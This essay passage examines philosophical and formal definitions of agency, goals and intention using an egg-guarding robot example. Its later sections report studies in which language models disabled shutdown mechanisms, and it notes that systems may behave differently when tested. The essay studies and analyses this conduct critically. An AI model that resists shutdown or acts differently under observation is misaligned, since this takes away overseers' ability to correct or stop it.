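Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, which Ristau took towards her plovers, we ask what a rational agent in the thing's position would believe and want, and predict that the thing will act accordingly.

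Predicting a chess program's next move from the currents in its chips would take far too long. But if we attribute to it the goal of winning and the knowledge that losing its queen would make that harder, we can guess that it will try to save the queen when she is under attack.

Dennett argued in 1981 that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it really has them, because there is nothing more to having them. On this view, a chess program that defends its queen wants to save it, at least in a modest sense, whether or not the program experiences anything. Many people would call this desire a convenient fiction.

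One objection is that goals would then depend on the observer, since a Martian who could calculate the path of every particle wouldn't need the intentional stance. Dennett replied that the Martian would miss something real. People can order the same shares by telephone or by letter, and a Martian who saw only moving particles wouldn't notice what these actions have in common. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he added that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list, even if nobody ever notices it.

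This answers part of the objection, since whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on who looks for it. But Dennett also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with some exceptions, and that there might be nothing further to settle which was right. One observer might say the program is protecting its queen, and the other that it is keeping its strongest pieces. Searle thought that only a link to consciousness could remove this kind of indefiniteness.

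### Four definitions and one robot

Since 2018, computer scientists have proposed several definitions of agency, goals and intention that are precise enough to apply to software. A made-up example helps to compare them. A robot stands in front of an egg. In each round, a ball rolls towards the egg from the left or the right, with equal probability, and the robot moves to one side. If the robot moves to the ball's side, it stops the ball. Otherwise the ball breaks the egg, and someone puts down a new egg. Suppose the robot stops every ball.

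Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A *device* explanation is a rule that links what a system senses to what it does, such as "move towards the ball". An *agent* explanation names a goal, such as "keep the egg whole", and assumes that the system mostly does whatever serves that goal best. They give each kind a probability of one half to start with and then apply Bayes' rule:

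P(agent, given the behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

*A* is how probable the agent explanations make the observed behaviour, and *D* is how probable the device explanations make it.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, its path was hundreds of millions of times more probable under the device explanations than under the agent explanations. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was over 900 times more probable under the agent explanations. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

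Orseau and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as an agent or a device depends on which explanations the observer allows. In one trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent if agents could change their goals, and otherwise as a device. In another trial it turned whenever it met a wall, and counted as a device. Avoiding walls could not be identified as its goal, because the calculation included only goals of reaching a balloon.

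Neither the rule nor the goal is clearly the better description of the egg robot, because the two are about equally simple and predict the same movements. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about thermostats, which they contrast with a network that plays the board game Go. The network's mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, but its goal takes only one short sentence to state.

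Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that exactly fits a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but only by accident, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently.

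We could test the robot by changing the floor so that balls roll past the egg if left alone but bounce into it if the robot stops them. A robot with the goal of protecting the egg should learn to keep out of the way. One that kept stopping balls would be like the chicks that chased their food away. Kenton and colleagues write that a system must be "aware" of such a change to adapt, but they mean only that it could have learned about the change, for example from repeated trials.

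Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone fails this test, because if someone connected it to a cooler instead of a heater, it would go on switching the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most programs that stop learning after training in the same way.

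This criterion resembles the agent-or-designer version of the awareness requirement, except that the process that creates a program may be another program, which needn't be aware of anything. Natural selection also seems to count as such a process. Birds would have evolved different shells if hard ones had killed embryos, so eggshells together with their evolution would meet the criterion. Including the process of creation therefore seems to extend the criterion to functions as well as goals.

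MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat having a goal as a matter of degree. On their definition, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal helps to predict what it does. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each outcome a value, such as +1 if the egg survives and −1 if it breaks.
2. For each possible level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system except its goal and how well it does.
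3. Choose the behaviour from step 2 that best predicts the system, and work out the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the same average for pure guessing.

Suppose the robot stops only 80% of the balls. The best prediction is then an 80% chance of stopping each ball, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference is 0.19, which is also the score MacDermott and colleagues calculate for a mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time.

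| Balls the robot stops | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A robot that lets every ball hit the egg gets the same score as one that blocks every ball. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and they suggest that anyone who wants to distinguish the two robots add a minus sign. A harder problem is that a robot with a fixed rule scores as highly as one that would adapt. The score is also zero for any outcome the system can't affect, so even a guard who tries hard to protect the contents of an empty crate scores zero.

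*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what an agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will destroy it. Anscombe similarly concluded that a man who pumps poisoned water only because it is his job does not intend to poison anyone.

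We could apply this to the robot by putting the egg in a steel box, so that the egg is safe wherever the robot goes. If the robot's only reason for moving towards the balls was to protect the egg, it should now have no preference between the two sides. But if its designers had rewarded it for touching balls, it would still go to them, and the egg's safety would have been a side effect.

An agent can also intend something as a means to an end. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. It intends to stay on only so that it can fetch the coffee. In practice, researchers have to infer such intentions from behaviour. Ward and colleagues show that this works if the agent keeps choosing the best action when conditions change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, though few real systems are that consistent.

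None of the four definitions mentions consciousness. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition based on Kenton and colleagues' and calls it functional, not phenomenal. It also acknowledges that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. Jonas would probably say that a machine could meet all these conditions and still have nothing at stake.

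In 2025 Tom Everitt and his colleagues studied *language models*, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing. A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be fully using the ability it has. To tell these apart, Everitt's team measured each model's abilities separately, calculated how well it could do the task by using them fully, and compared this with how well it did. Most of the models did worse than their abilities allowed, so success at a task is an unreliable guide to how strongly a model is directed at it.

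### Doubts about measuring goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a system fits the model a researcher has chosen for it.

Some of the counterexamples to the formula of MacDermott and colleagues do little to undermine it. One is a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and another is a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. In both cases, nothing the system does affects the result, so the formula gives a score of zero, which seems right.

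Scheffler raised the more serious problem that the same behaviour can fit many goals. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat. Whenever a description of its goal passes every test, someone can add an untested detail.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that one system's best action often depends on what others do. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to allow for the other's choice, and the calculations soon become too long to carry out. They suggest watching how systems behave in realistic simulations instead of trying to measure their goals.

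Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly and can store the same goal in many different ways. But testing the networks on examples from both tasks would have told the two groups apart, so the result shows only that this way of reading the numbers failed to detect a difference that existed.

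Rajcic and Søgaard are right that every measurement depends on which goals a researcher thinks of testing, but this doesn't make the results subjective. Once someone asks whether the robot would keep stopping balls after the egg was gone, the answer depends on the robot. As with the goose and her egg, a series of such questions can narrow down what the robot is protecting, even if they never produce a single complete description.

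Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) bases a system's goals on its history, building on the selected-effects theory of biological functions. One of its examples is AlexNet, a program that labels pictures. During training, AlexNet receives a picture with the correct label and adjusts itself to make that label more likely. It has the function of labelling pictures, but its labels don't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin compares it to a heart, which has a function but no goals.

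*Reinforcement learning* is different because the program learns from rewards, and its actions affect what happens next. One common method estimates the value of each action and corrects the estimate by an amount based on this formula:

reward now + γ × (value of the best next action) − current estimate

The number γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot shuts a gate in the evening and gets no reward for it. The next morning it can collect an unbroken egg, which it has learned is worth 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and the robot's current estimate for shutting the gate is 0, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate rises, although shutting the gate has never earned a point directly. In this way a program can learn to protect something now because of what it will gain later. Butlin argues that only systems with a history of this sort have goals of their own.

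Butlin's account separates machines that the behavioural definitions treat alike. Engineers could train a second program to copy the robot by giving it the correct action for each situation. MacDermott and colleagues' method would give both programs the same score, but Butlin holds that the copy has no goal, because its training never depended on the results of its actions. He also disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about programs that have stopped learning. He counts them as agents if they learned in the right way, because that learning still explains what they do.

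In 2022 Butlin argued that models trained only to predict the next word aren't agents, because during training their predictions don't affect the text that follows. He noted that developers sometimes trained such models further by reinforcement learning. Such further training has since become common and often involves tasks with many steps, so his argument no longer rules out agency in many of the models people now use. Even so, he says his account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

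### Intention and awareness as scores

Two proposals from 2026 borrow the vocabulary of mind while explicitly making no claim about consciousness. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, use "intentionality" for behaviour that resembles acting with an intention, not for aboutness. Their test gives a system 0 to 4 points for each of five features:

- *Purpose:* It keeps to a stable objective.
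- *Foresight:* It anticipates the consequences of what it does.
- *Volition:* It starts things that nobody told it to do.
- *Temporal commitment:* It keeps to its plans over time and after interruptions.
- *Coherence:* Its steps fit together as means to its ends.

The average places a system on one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer human supervision. For example, Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a program that drafts contracts and revises them with little oversight. They give it an average of about 3.0, which puts it on the second-highest level, and suggest that a lawyer approve its most important clauses.

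They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the test. Another weakness is that a simple average lets a high score on one feature make up for a low score on another. A system with no points for purpose and full marks for everything else would score 3.2, higher than the contract program. Such a system may be impossible, since it is hard to see how steps could fit together as means without an end. If so, the five features aren't separate enough to average this way.

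In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose measuring awareness instead of consciousness. They define a machine's awareness as its ability to process, store, retrieve and use information for goal-directed action. Awareness in this sense comes in degrees and has several dimensions, so a swarm of firefighting drones and a program that reads medical scans could have different awareness profiles. They compare it to Block's access consciousness, but say that awareness doesn't require a single subject to whom the information is available.

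Meertens and colleagues define awareness partly in terms of goal-directed action, so a machine that uses information to pursue a goal is to some extent aware by definition. Even an incubator would qualify, because it uses a temperature reading to keep the eggs warm. The definition may be useful for comparing machines, but it can't settle whether purpose requires awareness, because people who think it does presumably mean something more by "awareness".

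### Models that interfered with being switched off

In 2025 the research group Palisade gave language models simple tasks on a computer and told them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and kept working. Many people thought this showed that the models were trying to survive.

The behaviour had a protective effect, since it kept the models running. But it could have been like the coffee robot's resistance, a means of finishing the job. Ward and colleagues' definition suggests how to separate the two possibilities by changing one condition at a time:

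| Change to the test | A model that aims to keep running | A model that aims to finish the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Another computer will finish the tasks | Still has a reason to interfere | No longer has a reason |
| The tasks are already complete | Still has a reason to interfere | No longer has a reason |
| The computer will restart in an hour, but the shutdown cancels the tasks | Has much less reason to interfere | Still has a reason |

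Like outcome devaluation in rats, these tests change the value of one outcome and leave the rest unchanged.

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda changed a different condition. They noticed that the original instructions left unclear whether completing the models' tasks mattered more than allowing the shutdown. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. A strong goal of survival should have led the models to interfere as before, because the shutdown would still have switched them off. More likely, the models had been trying to follow their instructions and had given the tasks too much weight.

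This doesn't completely rule out a goal of survival. A guard who is afraid of dying may stay at his post because he is more afraid of disobeying orders. Similarly, a model might have some tendency to keep itself running that a clear instruction outweighs.

Later in 2025, Palisade's researchers reported that some models still interfered with shutdown despite clearer instructions, and that interference increased when models were told they would never run again afterwards. That shouldn't matter to a model whose only goal is to finish its tasks, since it can't finish them after the shutdown in either case. The result is therefore some evidence that the interference wasn't only about finishing tasks. But language models have learned from many stories in which people and robots fight for their lives, so telling a model that it will never run again might lead it to imitate those characters.

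### The gaming problem

A language model has learned from text in which people describe their pains and fears in detail, so it can produce signs of feeling, such as saying that it is afraid of being switched off, whether or not it feels anything. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the *gaming problem*. The model doesn't have to be trying to deceive anyone.

A model that feels nothing might output "I don't want to die" as often as one that is afraid. If so, the statement should not change our estimate of whether the model has feelings. A denial of feelings should not change it either, because developers can train a model to deny having feelings as easily as to claim them.

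People find such words hard to discount. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent language *linguistic pareidolia*, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Users of the early chatbot ELIZA already credited it with understanding, although it relied on superficial tricks. People also describe a film of moving triangles and circles as a chase or a fight, and young children attribute purposes to mountains. Meertens and colleagues mention a 2024 survey in which people who used a language model more were also more inclined to attribute experiences to it.

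Freire and colleagues point out that some attributions of mental states to machines may still be correct. The gaming problem likewise gives us reason to distrust one kind of evidence, but it doesn't prove that machines feel nothing. Birch and Andrews suggest looking instead for computational features that machines might share with animals that feel, although this requires knowing which features matter.

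Goals are easier to test than feelings because a goal affects how a machine responds when conditions change. But these tests can also be gamed. Chiappetta and Mahari warn that a system may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

### Why an unfelt goal can still do harm

Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a car chasing a man shows why a harmful goal matters even if nobody feels it. If sensors steer the car, the man is in as much danger as if a driver who hated him were steering it. He needs to know whether the car will follow him round a corner and what would make it stop, and neither answer depends on whether the car feels anything.

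The same is true of a machine that prevents people from switching it off. Kenton and colleagues mention that a competent agent might pursue self-preservation because it helps with almost any other goal. The coffee robot shows how this could happen without any fear of death. It also matters to developers whether staying on is a machine's final goal or a means to something else. They can write clearer instructions for a model that interferes only because its instructions are ambiguous, but if it aims to keep running whatever its task, they may have to change its training or put the switch out of its reach.

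Harm without a felt intention also creates a legal problem, because courts often have to decide what someone intended or foresaw. Chiappetta and Mahari describe cases in which a program causes harm through a long chain of steps that no person chose. The developer may not have had the state of mind that the law requires, the user may have been too far removed from the decision, and the program can't bear legal responsibility. They therefore want people to supervise programs more closely as the programs' behaviour becomes more like intentional action. That recommendation would make sense even if the programs felt nothing.

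If a machine could suffer, its developers would have to consider what it would be like for the machine to be switched off, or to be trained to accept being switched off. Testing the machine's goals can't show whether it has feelings, and a machine that never resisted being switched off might still have them.
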